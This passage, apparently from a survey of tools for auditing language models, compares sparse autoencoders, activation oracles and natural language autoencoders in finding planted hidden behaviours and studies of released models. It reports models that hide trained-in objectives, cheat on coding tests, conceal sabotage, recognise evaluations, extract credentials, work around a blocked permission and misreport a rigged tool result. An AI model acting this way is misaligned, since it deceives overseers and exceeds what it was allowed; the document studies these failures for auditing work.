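To find out why the tools differed, Zhong and colleagues computed each tool's score for five of the fields in 80 car-buying models. They measured how much of the variation in the scores depended on which field was being scored, and how much more depended on whether that field was in the rule. Being in the rule accounted for a further 55.5% of the variation with relevance patching, 19.0% with gradients, and between 0.1% and 2.1% with three ways of scoring SAE features.

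Every input mentions all ten fields, so features for colour and brand can be active whether or not the model uses colour or brand to decide. In one SAE variant, 32.9% of the variation depended simply on which field it was. The list of active features described what was in the text, as a probe would, but the auditor needed to know what affected the decision.

Ranking SAE features by gradient removed most of the dependence on the field's identity, but the scores still contained almost no information about the rule. Zhong and colleagues suggest that SAE features don't break up the gradient well. The labels may also be part of the problem, because this analysis counted a feature towards a field only if the feature's description mentioned the field. The SAEs were public ones that the team hadn't retrained on the planted models, so they may have missed whatever the extra training changed.

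Zhong and colleagues argue that tools which fail in such a simple setting are unlikely to solve harder audits. This is a fair warning on the question of use, but Pando gives the auditor the names of all ten fields, so it doesn't test discovery, where the case for SAEs is strongest.

Attribution can also recover planted rules from outputs alone, if the auditor measures the output on a suitable scale. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, tested SHAP on models that return probabilities without writing any text, using 86 cases with hidden triggers. When either of two triggers was enough to activate a rule, SHAP recovered how they combined in 57.1 to 82.1% of cases using probabilities, and in 89.3 to 100% using log-odds. For example, if either missed payments or unverified income alone brings the probability of refusal close to 1, adding the other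 can barely raise it. Log-odds spread out the values near 0 and 1, so the auditor can still see the difference.

### AuditBench: finding a behaviour through conversation

Pando's auditors couldn't choose what to ask the model. In AuditBench, the auditor is an AI agent that can hold as many conversations with the model as its budget allows. The agent knows the model has a hidden behaviour but not what kind.

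Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B model. The behaviours include flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The team trained four models for each behaviour, 56 in total. Half the models learned the behaviour from conversations that demonstrate it and half from documents that describe it. The team then used one of two methods to train each model not to admit to the behaviour.

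The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote up to 25,000 tokens in each run and then made ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess captured the planted behaviour. The team tested 13 set-ups, with 16 runs per model in each.

With ordinary conversation only, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. With the best set-up, it succeeded in 58.0%. In that set-up, a second language model wrote many varied texts, and the audited model continued them as raw text without chat formatting. Two similar set-ups, in which the audited model wrote the user's messages or continued an answer that someone else had begun, reached 53.2% and 51.6%. When the agent had to write its own inputs for the same three techniques, it succeeded in 34.5% to 35.0% of runs, no better than with ordinary conversation.

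The 58.0% success rate also depends heavily on how the team planted the behaviours. When models learned the behaviour from documents, the best set-up succeeded in 86.6% or 82.6% of runs, depending on how the models were trained not to admit to it. Its average for models that learned from conversations was therefore about 31%. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour may continue a new text with similar material. That is unlikely to help in auditing a bank's model that picked up a bias from past loan decisions.

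SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. As a group, the five white-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points on the models with stronger training against admissions.

The SAE tool always returned features from the same 50 prompts, after a language model had removed features about grammar and discarded tokens whose features had no common theme. The agent couldn't use the tool on a text it chose, so in a lending audit, for example, it couldn't have compared the active features for two applications that differed only in the applicant's nationality. AuditBench therefore tests only one way of giving an agent SAE features, and a more flexible tool might do better.

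### The behaviour on which SAEs helped

One clear exception was a set of models that expressed scepticism about AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific legislation. In one version, the agent found this bias in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary conversation and in 8 of 16 with SAEs. The SAE features related to AI governance and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy until the bias appeared.

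The SAE was useful here but not necessary. Two of the black-box set-ups with machine-written inputs each succeeded in 15 of 16 runs, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe activations in words, succeeded in 14. The team had used this model and 11 others to develop its tools, including the filter for SAE features, so the result may somewhat overstate how well the SAE and the other tools work.

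### Why an auditor may not use the evidence

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce relevant evidence without improving the audit. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

Agents often underused the tool they were given, or used it badly. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. When agents could write the beginning of the model's answer, they often chose words that the model would probably have used anyway.

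Some tools distracted agents from asking questions that would have worked. One set-up supplied summaries of earlier test conversations, and agents that read them questioned the model only about a third as often as agents without them. Another set-up steered the model towards honesty, and the model often claimed to have faults it didn't have. Agents followed these false leads, and their success rate fell to 22.3%.

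The third reason is that recognising evidence for a known answer is easier than working out the answer from the evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned only the expected test results. The SAE revealed features for the input and output formats of programming contests. Someone who knew about the cheating would see the connection, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed it. A bank's auditor who sees a feature for "rental agreements" could similarly fail to ask whether the model penalises tenants.

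The gap may be smaller for people or for more capable agents. Sheshadri and colleagues summarise games with human auditors. In one study, three of four teams found a planted objective. In another, black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that underperformed on purpose.

### Secrets that a model won't reveal

SAEs did better when the auditor knew what kind of secret to look for. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) gives an early example from *Taboo*, a game in which the model hints at a secret word without saying it. One model's word was "smile", and an SAE feature for that word was strongly active even though the model never wrote it.

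Cywiński and colleagues extended this to three families of models. The first played Taboo, the second followed a coded instruction in the prompt without revealing it, and the third gave advice suited to a woman or to a man while denying that it knew the user's gender. They told the auditor, a small language model, which kind of secret to look for and, in the simplest test, gave it one exchange with the audited model plus the output of one white-box tool.

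To choose which SAE features to show the auditor, the team scored each one:

score = average activation × log(1 / share of tokens on which the feature is active)

The second factor lowers the score of features that are active on almost any text. A feature with an average activation of 2 scores 9.2 if it is active on 1% of tokens, but 1.4 if it is active on half of them.

SAE features raised the auditor's success rate in most settings, and so did the logit lens, an older method that converts activations into likely next words. To check where the improvement came from, the team gave the auditor the same kind of information from the original model, which had no planted secret. This information either didn't help or misled the auditor, except in the case of the coded instructions, which the original model could partly decode. The tools were therefore detecting something the training had added.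 The auditor did better when shown the words closest to each feature's direction than when shown the feature's label.

When the auditor asked for the secret directly, a black-box method did even better. The team started the model's answer with words such as "My secret is:" and let the model finish. This and a similar method exceeded 90% success for the coded instructions and the user's gender, but did much worse for Taboo, where training had strongly suppressed the secret word. SAEs did worse on direct questions partly because a model can refuse to answer without drawing on its secret. An auditor should therefore record activations while the model is doing something that requires the knowledge, such as giving health advice when the secret is the user's gender.

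### Comparing two models by their answers

To learn what an update changed, an auditor can give both versions of the model the same prompts and look for patterns in the answers. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of doing this without access to either model's internals.

In the plain method, a language model describes how each pair of answers differs, software groups similar descriptions, and a language model summarises each group. In the SAE method, a separate "reader" model processes both sets of answers, and an SAE on the reader finds features that are active more often for one set. A language model then turns these features into statements such as "model A gives more confident advice".

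The team generated statements from 1,000 real chat prompts and tested them on 500 others. They measured each statement's frequency, the share of answer pairs to which it applies, and its accuracy, the share of those pairs in which it identifies the right model. Both scores are needed because an accurate statement may rarely apply. The statement that one model gives harmful advice was 100% accurate but applied to only 3.4% of pairs, so a test on a few dozen prompts could easily have missed the harmful advice.

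The two methods were about equally accurate, but the SAE method usually gave lower-level descriptions. For two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the plain method reported that one used more tables, while the SAE method reported more of the vertical bars and hyphens that make up tables. Both were right, as the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. Only the SAE method explicitly reported an increase in mathematical notation. For a model trained on risky financial advice, only the plain method reported that the average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68.

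Neither method found the planted behaviour in the model that assumed its user was a woman, although Cywiński and colleagues' methods had exposed it. Few of the chat prompts were likely to bring out the assumption, and Kempf and colleagues found that the model's answers never stated it. The SAE method couldn't make up for this because it used only the answers, not the planted model's activations. An auditor of a lending model would have to suspect a difference beforehand in order to include applications on which it could appear.

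### Reference feature atlases

Access to activations creates a different difficulty for comparisons. An SAE trained on one model doesn't show whether a feature is peculiar to that model or common to most models. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, address this by extending the crosscoder from two models to a panel of reference models, which share one list of feature strengths, z. Researchers label these features once. To audit a new model, the auditor runs the same text through the panel and the new model, keeps the encoder fixed and fits only a new decoder, D_new. She can then use two "channels":

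- The atlas channel is D_new itself. It shows how strongly the new model uses each feature that researchers have already labelled.
- The residual channel is a second SAE, trained on what the atlas fails to rebuild, r = h_new − D_new z, where h_new is the new model's activation. Its features need fresh labels.

In the lending example, the activation was (2, 1), with missed payments first and nationality second. If the atlas rebuilds this as (2, 0), the residual is (0, 1), so the second SAE has only nationality left to represent and can't mix it with missed payments. But if the panel's activations also predict nationality, the atlas rebuilds that too, and the residual channel doesn't flag it. The channel would therefore miss a bias that all the reference models share.

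Wu and Che tested this on Mistral and Qwen models with seven billion parameters, each time using a panel of four other models. They planted three objectives in both: promoting a fictional dessert brand, defending the ancient theory that planets move in epicycles, and promoting the Flying Spaghetti Monster. In all six runs, three for each model, the residual channel ranked a feature for the planted objective first. On Mistral, the best such feature ranked 12th with an ordinary SAE and ninth with a crosscoder. Wu and Che didn't retrain these alternatives for Qwen.

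The search had a large advantage, though, because it started from prompts that bring out the objective. Wu and Che trained the residual SAEs on the models' answers to these prompts and to control prompts, then ranked features by how much more active they were on the first set. The planted models showed their objective on every prompt in that set, so anyone who read the answers would have seen the dessert brand. An auditor who examined the top 20 features would have found the objective on Mistral with any of the three methods. The experiment shows that the residual channel isolates a behaviour well once the auditor has prompts that trigger it.

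Suppressing the top six directions reduced the share of answers showing the planted objective from 100% to zero. On the control prompts, the share was zero both before and after, so this result doesn't show that the models' other answers stayed intact. Wu and Che acknowledge that such interventions can make answers generic.

They also report a behaviour in Qwen that nobody had planted. The atlas fitted Qwen poorly when Qwen wasn't on the panel. Replacing Qwen's activations with the atlas's reconstruction then disturbed its next-token predictions about seven times as much as when Qwen was on the panel. On political prompts, the residual contained a group of features about emergency powers, suspending media during unrest, and putting public order before individual rights. Suppressing these features reduced refusals on one set of prompts from 100% to 64%, and law-and-order arguments on another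 from 100% to 42%. Answers to 100 prompts about subjects such as mathematics and recipes hardly changed.

This is evidence that the features affect Qwen's political answers, but there is no ground truth to check it against. An automated rubric scored the results. The control prompts weren't political, so they can't show whether the intervention also changed political answers unrelated to public order. Wu and Che limit the claim to these prompts and this panel of reference models. All four models had Western developers, and the same features might not have stood out against a different panel.

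### Why the results differ

SAEs helped Cywiński and colleagues' auditor and gave no reliable benefit in Pando. The tests differed in what the auditor knew, what she had to find out and who interpreted the features:

| Test | What the auditor knew or had | Who interpreted the features | Result with SAEs | Best result without SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | All ten fields and ten decisions | A language model that wrote a rule | No reliable gain | The model's own explanation when faithful, 8.8 points above the baseline; otherwise relevance patching, up to 4.7 points |
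| Sheshadri and colleagues | That a hidden behaviour existed | An agent that could question the model | Little benefit, with one clear exception | Text completion with machine-written inputs, 58.0% |
| Cywiński and colleagues | The kind of secret | A small language model | A gain in most settings | Finishing a prepared answer, over 90% in two settings |
| Kempf and colleagues | Answers from both models | A language model that wrote statements | Similar accuracy, more low-level detail | The plain method, similar accuracy |
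| Wu and Che | Prompts that trigger the behaviour, and controls | The researchers, who knew the objective | First with the residual channel, 12th with an ordinary SAE | Not tested |

Much of the difference probably comes from what the auditor has to find out. To guess whether a model assumes a male or female user, the auditor only needs to see which gender is represented in the activations. In Pando, all the fields are represented, and the auditor has to determine which ones the model uses. In AuditBench, the auditor has to discover the behaviour before testing for it.

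The baselines also differed in how much an SAE could improve on them. Cywiński and colleagues' auditor gets no information about the secret from a refusal, so even a weak signal from the activations helps. Sheshadri and colleagues' agent could instead ask another question. Some planted behaviours, such as flattery, appeared in ordinary answers, so an SAE could add little.

Results for black-box methods also conflict. Writing the start of the model's answer worked very well for Cywiński and colleagues. In AuditBench, it worked no better than ordinary conversation unless another model wrote the inputs. Cywiński and colleagues had tuned their opening words on separate examples, while AuditBench's agent had to invent its own. AuditBench's models had also learned to resist this kind of attack. In Pando, the same technique produced false explanations from models that had learned to give them. A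 bank that starts its model's answer with "refused because" might get the true reason or only the kind of reason the model has learned to write.

Nobody has run all these tests with the same models, SAEs and auditors, so it's unclear how much each difference contributes to the results. The training method alone could matter a great deal, because results varied widely among Szablewski and colleagues' versions of the same quirk. A bank that wants to test its own audit should therefore plant each behaviour in several ways, including through the data it normally uses to train its lending model. It should also give auditors some copies of the model with nothing planted, and check anything they report in those copies before counting it as a false alarm.

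## Audits of released models and real datasets

When nobody has planted a behaviour, researchers have no known answer to check an audit against. They need other evidence, such as an intervention that changes the output, results from a second tool or examples in the training data. Two detailed sets of cases come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which examined their own models.

### Persona features in GPT-4o

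Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated prompts, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports that fine-tuning on bad advice has the same effect. After fine-tuning on incorrect car maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery when asked for quick ways to make money.

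The team wanted to know how such narrow training could have such broad effects. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer, then looked for features that fine-tuning had strengthened:

1. Run the model before and after fine-tuning on 44 prompts that might bring out misaligned answers, and record each feature's average strength.
2. Rank the features by how much they increased, and keep 1,000 of them.
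3. Steer the original model with each feature, and keep the ten that cause the most misalignment while leaving at most 10% of answers incoherent.
4. Label those ten from the texts that activate them most strongly.

The feature with the greatest effect ranked tenth in step 2, and another of the final ten ranked 573rd. An auditor who examined only the nine features that had increased most would have missed all ten, so the steering in step 3 was essential.

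The strongest feature, which the team labelled "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters and to jailbreaks that ask the model to play a persona. Several others respond to sarcasm, including long passages of sarcastic bad advice. The team suggests that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, along with their other behaviour.

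Steering towards the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The second result is better evidence of what fine-tuning changed, because it reduced a behaviour the models already had. But the toxic persona is only part of the explanation. Steering towards it produced more illegal recommendations without more factual errors, while steering towards a sarcasm feature could produce factual errors. No single feature reproduced the mixture of bad behaviours in any of the fine-tuned models.

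Reading what a model writes, a much simpler method, provided some support. When the team used reinforcement learning to reward reasoning models for bad answers, the models sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning. The researchers also say that SAEs let them make progress faster than simpler ways of finding directions. That is their judgement of their own project, so it doesn't show how much an SAE would help another team.

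Outsiders can't repeat the work on GPT-4o because its weights are private. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in four models with public weights, so the explanation doesn't depend on one company's model or SAE. Fine-tuning again strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. Steering single features made previously aligned models give misaligned answers in up to 62% of cases, and brought the rate of such answers in misaligned models back close to its original level.

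### Finding problems in training data

The toxic persona feature could also give an early warning about training data. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples with different shares of incorrect answers. The feature became substantially more active when only 5% of the health advice or code was bad. The misalignment score was still zero at that point, and misalignment appeared only when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad.

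A company that fine-tunes a medical chatbot on old conversations could use this measurement to detect the data's effect on the model before the usual tests showed any harm. But the measurement comes from the fine-tuned model's activations, so it doesn't identify the bad examples. The company would still have to check the advice in the conversations, which a language model or a doctor could do without an SAE.

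The warning also relies on a feature that the team had chosen because it distinguished models already known to be misaligned. To see how much this mattered, they repeated the ranking using only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 test prompts. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 that had increased most. A person reading the 100 labels might have noticed them, but would have needed test prompts to find out what they did. In a separate experiment, the toxic persona feature was more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems, although that model scored zero on the main misalignment test. The model had become more deceptive on other tests, so the feature may detect more than the behaviour used to select it.

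Researchers can also start from a feature and look for related text. Vetter and colleagues traced their persona features to text in a sample of one million documents from a public training corpus, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Having these passages to read is more useful to a developer than having only the label "toxic persona". But finding them doesn't establish that the model learned the persona from them. Testing that would require training models with and without such text and comparing them.

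These applications use SAEs to examine how text changed a model, unlike the earlier study of news headlines. The result in lending is less encouraging, as Tripathy and Buckmann couldn't trace the racial difference they had measured to particular SAE features.

### SAE features in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (February 2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, its published account of how it tested the model, says the company experimented with SAE features, attribution graphs and activation oracles in its alignment assessment. Anthropic used such methods to investigate particular behaviours, such as misreporting a tool's results or switching languages unexpectedly. It also examined emotion-related features during "answer thrashing", in which the model repeatedly writes a wrong answer although its own calculations give the right one.

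Anthropic used a simpler method than an SAE to study evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. It computed a direction from the difference between the model's activations on a prompt that mentioned testing and on a matched prompt that didn't. It then steered the model away from this direction and reran its behavioural tests.

Anthropic reported some increases in misaligned behaviour, including a greater ability to conceal sabotage, but none that affected its decision to deploy Opus 4.6. The SAE features therefore helped to explain particular incidents without changing that decision. Automated tests of the model's behaviour had found the misreported tool results first.

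Two months later, white-box methods had a larger role in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. Its section on the model's internals covers aggressive actions, attempts to hide wrongdoing and large-scale monitoring of activations during reinforcement learning. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on the card, the SAE used activations from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, and gradients helped identify which features influenced the model's output. Feature labels included "strategic manipulation" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

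In one incident, the model tried to extract passwords or similar credentials from a running program's memory. *Section 4b*, from the same set of notes, lists three features that were active at the time, for security risks, unsafe code and persistence after failure. In another incident, features for evasion and concealment were active as the model wrote a workaround for a blocked permission setting. These labels add little to what someone could learn by reading the code. Suppressing features of this kind was more informative, because it sometimes made the model more aggressive, as discussed earlier.

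Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview largely because the model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, and that decision didn't depend on the SAE findings. Outside researchers can't rerun these analyses without the model's weights and the SAE, so they have to take the published cases largely on trust.

The LessWrong post *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that some of Anthropic's conclusions about this later model are more confident than its methods justify. One concern is that the evaluator models mostly come from the same family as the model under test, so they may share its assumptions. The same concern applies to newer tools that use one language model to describe another's activations.

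### Activation oracles: asking questions about activations

SAE features need labels before a person can use them. An activation oracle avoids this step by answering questions about activations in ordinary language. It is a copy of the model that researchers fine-tune for the task. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, put a question in the oracle's prompt, along with placeholder tokens where the activations will go. After the oracle's second layer, they change the activation at each placeholder:

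h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

Here h is the placeholder's activation and v is the activation the auditor wants to ask about. The formula gives the added activation the same length as h, so an oracle can accept activations of very different sizes, but their original lengths are lost. In the earlier lending example, where the two numbers represented missed payments and nationality, the oracle would receive the same input for (2, 1) and (4, 2).

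Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples with known answers. Some were questions about instructions at the start of a conversation, such as to talk like a pirate. Others were yes/no questions about a text. In a third group, the oracles had to give the words just before or after the point where the activations came from.

They also tested the oracles on the secret-keeping models from Cywiński and colleagues' experiments. In the word-guessing game Taboo, an oracle found the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. For coded instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%. The oracle also detected the user's assumed gender better than the best earlier white-box method, which used SAE features. On each of four auditing tasks, oracles at least matched the best white-box method, and on three they at least matched the best method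 of any kind.

One of those tasks was to find out what fine-tuning had changed. The researchers gave the oracle the difference between a model's activations before and after training on risky financial advice. The oracle could identify the financial theme even when the prompt was unrelated to money. Other researchers can repeat this work because the team released its code and trained oracles, and three of the four models it used have public weights.

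An activation oracle's correct answer may reveal little about the model under audit. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can reconstruct the text around an activation and answer from it. For example, if an auditor asks whether a lending model represents an applicant as foreign, the oracle might recover an address in Lagos from the activation and infer the answer itself. The oracle would be right about the applicant, but the lending model might never have made that inference.

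The question can also influence the answer. Rewording a question changed test scores by up to ten percentage points for oracles trained by a team at Anthropic. One oracle, asked about a model's answer on bypassing electronic locks, gave a confident but made-up explanation about making a brand name memorable. The team's narrow training data probably made these problems worse, but a leading question would be risky in any audit.

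### Natural language autoencoders: descriptions without a question

The same team, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a method that doesn't require a question. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, rebuilds an activation as an SAE does, but with English text in place of a list of features. It has two parts, both copied from the model under study:

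- The verbalizer receives an activation h and writes a description z, usually in four or five short passages.
- The reconstructor receives only z and tries to rebuild h. It uses the model's layers up to the one that produced h.

Training minimises the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², where h is the original activation and ĥ is the rebuilt one. The reconstructor learns directly from this error, while the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for descriptions that allow more accurate reconstruction.

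The objective doesn't require readable English, so the two parts could develop a private code, and some early runs did produce garbled text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both parts on summaries by another Claude model, which guessed what would be important to a language model at that point in a text. They then penalized the verbalizer for moving too far from this style. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, so the descriptions probably didn't depend much on a hidden code.

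The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The trained NLAs scored between 0.6 and 0.8, after starting at 0.3 to 0.4. The descriptions therefore omit a good deal, and what they omit could matter to a decision.

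### What the sentences revealed about Claude Opus 4.6

The clearest success involves early versions of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation, the model replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared, and replacing that word with "champagne" didn't stop the Russian reply. In five such conversations, the descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual reply early on and rarely mentioned other languages.

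This made the researchers suspect that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This is strong independent evidence for the explanation, although outsiders can't check the private data. A direct search for mismatched languages might have found the same fault, but the NLA gave the researchers a reason to look for it.

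In another case, Opus 4.6 solved an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged its calculator to return 492, but the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had computed the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this, because a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active early and influenced the answer more than a feature for numbers ending in 92 did. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers didn't conclude that the model had planned to deceive the user.

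They could also edit a description and use the reconstructor to turn the edit into a steering direction:

direction = reconstruction of the edited text − reconstruction of the original text

In one test, a prompt asked for an odd number, but a preceding line of code rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always chose an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with the resulting direction. It then gave odd numbers more often, and a random direction had less effect. However, the original behaviour changed with small details of the prompt and didn't appear to be reproducible through Anthropic's public service.

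The most important application was measuring evaluation awareness, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it than in ordinary use. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each answer and counted the answer as showing awareness if any of the tokens' descriptions referred to a test. Awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never wrote that it might be in a test. Two of 50 ordinary coding sessions (4%) also counted as showing awareness, and both were about designing evaluations.

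As expected, steering towards a separately computed direction for evaluation awareness raised the measure, and steering away lowered it. Making prompts more realistic also lowered the measure or left it unchanged in all 11 evaluations tested, as expected. The percentages are hard to interpret because the rule flags an answer if even one of its 50 descriptions is positive. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in 1,000 at random, those errors alone would flag about 5% of answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only for comparisons, and acknowledge that a linear probe, or asking the model afterwards, might detect the same thing.

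One comparison of NLAs with SAEs used a model that Marks and colleagues had trained, in an earlier study, to exploit known biases in its reward system. Without access to the training data, auditing agents with an NLA could discover that exploiting these biases was the underlying cause of the model's behavior. SAEs didn't reliably help, because they revealed separate habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not what connected them. The NLA had an advantage because it started as a copy of the audited model and so inherited some of what that model had learned. When agents could search the original training text, this worked well and the NLA added nothing.

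### Why a good reconstruction may be a bad explanation

Anthropic's public announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the training objective doesn't support such a strong description. A text can contain enough information to rebuild an activation while falsely describing what the activation does.

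Return to the activation (2, 1), in a lending model that uses missed payments and ignores nationality. Compare two descriptions:

- The applicant missed payments and is Nigerian. The model refuses her because of the missed payments.
- The applicant missed payments and is Nigerian. The model refuses her because of her nationality.

The first sentence is the same in both versions and could be enough to rebuild (2, 1). The second sentence gives an applicant the reason she was refused, but training rewards it only if its wording brings the reconstruction closer to the original activation, so the false version could score as well as the true one.

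Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that deleting true claims from a description usually harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones. But those claims were about the input text, such as which Korean dynasty it mentioned, and nobody had tested claims about the model's reasoning in this way. Deleting false claims also did more harm when they were related to the text, which Šekrst and Geld take as a sign that the score measures how close a claim is to the text's subject rather than whether it is true.

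They make a similar point about evaluation awareness. The checks show that something in the activations differs between tests and ordinary use. It could represent being tested, or just artificial prompts and familiar exam formats. Steering can show that this signal affects the answer, but describing it as a "belief" requires separate evidence.

An experiment in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) supports the general objection. Researchers made one claim in each description false. The altered descriptions could still be matched to their own activations from a set of alternatives 94.9% of the time, compared with 95.0% for the originals. The signal favouring the true versions was far too weak to check individual claims reliably.

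Longer training may not solve this. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether NLAs could reveal hidden knowledge and detect when a hint had misled a model or when a model had made something up without saying so. Results on all the tests improved early in training, but some auditing results later got worse. Changes such as using activations from several layers and tokens reduced the number of false claims and improved audit results. These changes make the descriptions more useful, but an auditor still can't assume that any particular claim is true.

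### Sentences and feature lists as audit evidence

| | SAE features | Activation oracle | Natural language autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor supplies | An activation | An activation and a question | An activation |
| What comes back | Active features, their strengths and labels | An answer in words | Several short descriptive passages |
| Typical error | A misleading label or a missing feature | A guess based on the question or nearby text | An invented detail or a false account of the model's reasoning |
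| A useful first check | Compare the label with weak and strong examples | Reword the question, including in a neutral form | Look for the same theme at several tokens |
| How to test an effect on the output | Ablate or steer the feature | Use a separate intervention | Edit the description and steer with the difference |

The main advantage of SAE features as evidence is that the measurement is separate from the label. If an auditor decides that "applicant's nationality" is a bad label, she can replace it and keep the recorded feature strengths. Anyone with the same model and SAE can reproduce those strengths, apart from small numerical differences. With an NLA, the words are the measurement, and the verbalizer samples them at random, so the same activation can produce different descriptions.

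Sentences are better than SAE features at expressing combinations that have no entry in the SAE's dictionary. In the Russian example, the explanation had to describe the user as well as the language. This expressiveness also makes errors harder to recognise, because the verbalizer is a language model and its output may contain inferences absent from the original model. An SAE is much less able to add such inferences, although the labels later given to its features can introduce them.

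An NLA writes up to about 500 tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token in conversations longer than about 10,000 tokens. SAEs need little enough compute that they might be able to monitor much more text. An auditor could use them to select suspicious passages, use an NLA on a few tokens in each, and then test any explanation with an intervention. Anthropic combined the methods in a similar way in its arithmetic case, but started with the NLA and used the features as a check.

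### How often the tools miss something

None of these cases shows how often the methods miss a problem that exists. The OpenAI team knew about emergent misalignment before looking for features, had prompts that produced it and could easily recognise the bad answers. Anthropic's published cases are ones in which its tools helped. To estimate a miss rate, readers would need to know how many investigations a company attempted and how many of the unsuccessful ones had something to find. The same problem applies to discoveries by outsiders, such as Wu and Che's public-order features in Qwen.

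In one of Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 had a simulated opportunity to blackmail an engineer and sometimes wrote that it might be in a test. The NLA detected this awareness less often than the model expressed it in its answers. Sampling explains part of the gap. If signs of awareness appeared at 2% of an answer's tokens, a random sample of 50 tokens would miss all of them about 36% of the time. But the NLA's descriptions of tokens right next to the written statements didn't mention a test either, so taking more samples wouldn't fully solve the problem.

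Researchers could measure misses more systematically with transcripts like these, in which the model's own words partly show what an auditor should find. They would give an auditor the activations but not the text, and count how many written statements she failed to detect. This would still test only for things that models sometimes put into words. For behaviour that a model never mentions, the closest substitute is to test auditors on planted behaviours, and SAEs gave auditors little help in finding those in AuditBench.

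## Studies of people who use the explanations

The OpenAI and Anthropic researchers who investigated their own models were experts in the tools they used. Studies of other people using SAE features are few and small, and they measure different outcomes. Suppose a loan officer reads that a feature for missed payments contributed to a refusal. A study could measure whether she likes the explanation, whether it helps her predict the model's decision on the next application, or whether it helps her make a better decision herself, such as overruling the model when it has misread the file.

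An explanation can improve one of these outcomes without improving another. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, warn that liking an explanation doesn't make someone better at predicting the model. An officer who can predict every refusal may still accept the wrong ones, because she knows what the model will do but not whether it is right.

### Five researchers and a news classifier

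In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) tested SAEfarer, a tool that relates SAE features to a text classifier's predictions and mistakes. The classifier sorts news articles into world, sports, business, and science and technology. The SAE has 6,144 features, eight of which are active on each token.

The user picks a predicted topic and a true topic, such as "business" and "science and technology". For each feature, the tool calculates what share of the articles that activate it have that combination, then ranks the features by this share. The top features are those most closely associated with that mistake. A lender could use the same ranking to look for features associated with loans that the model approved but the borrower failed to repay.

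The participants were five PhD students who research interpretability or explainability and already knew about SAEs. Each had a two-hour video call with the team. After a presentation and a tutorial, they answered practice questions about another model so the team could check that they read the charts correctly. They then explored the news classifier freely for 30 minutes, filled in a questionnaire and gave an interview.

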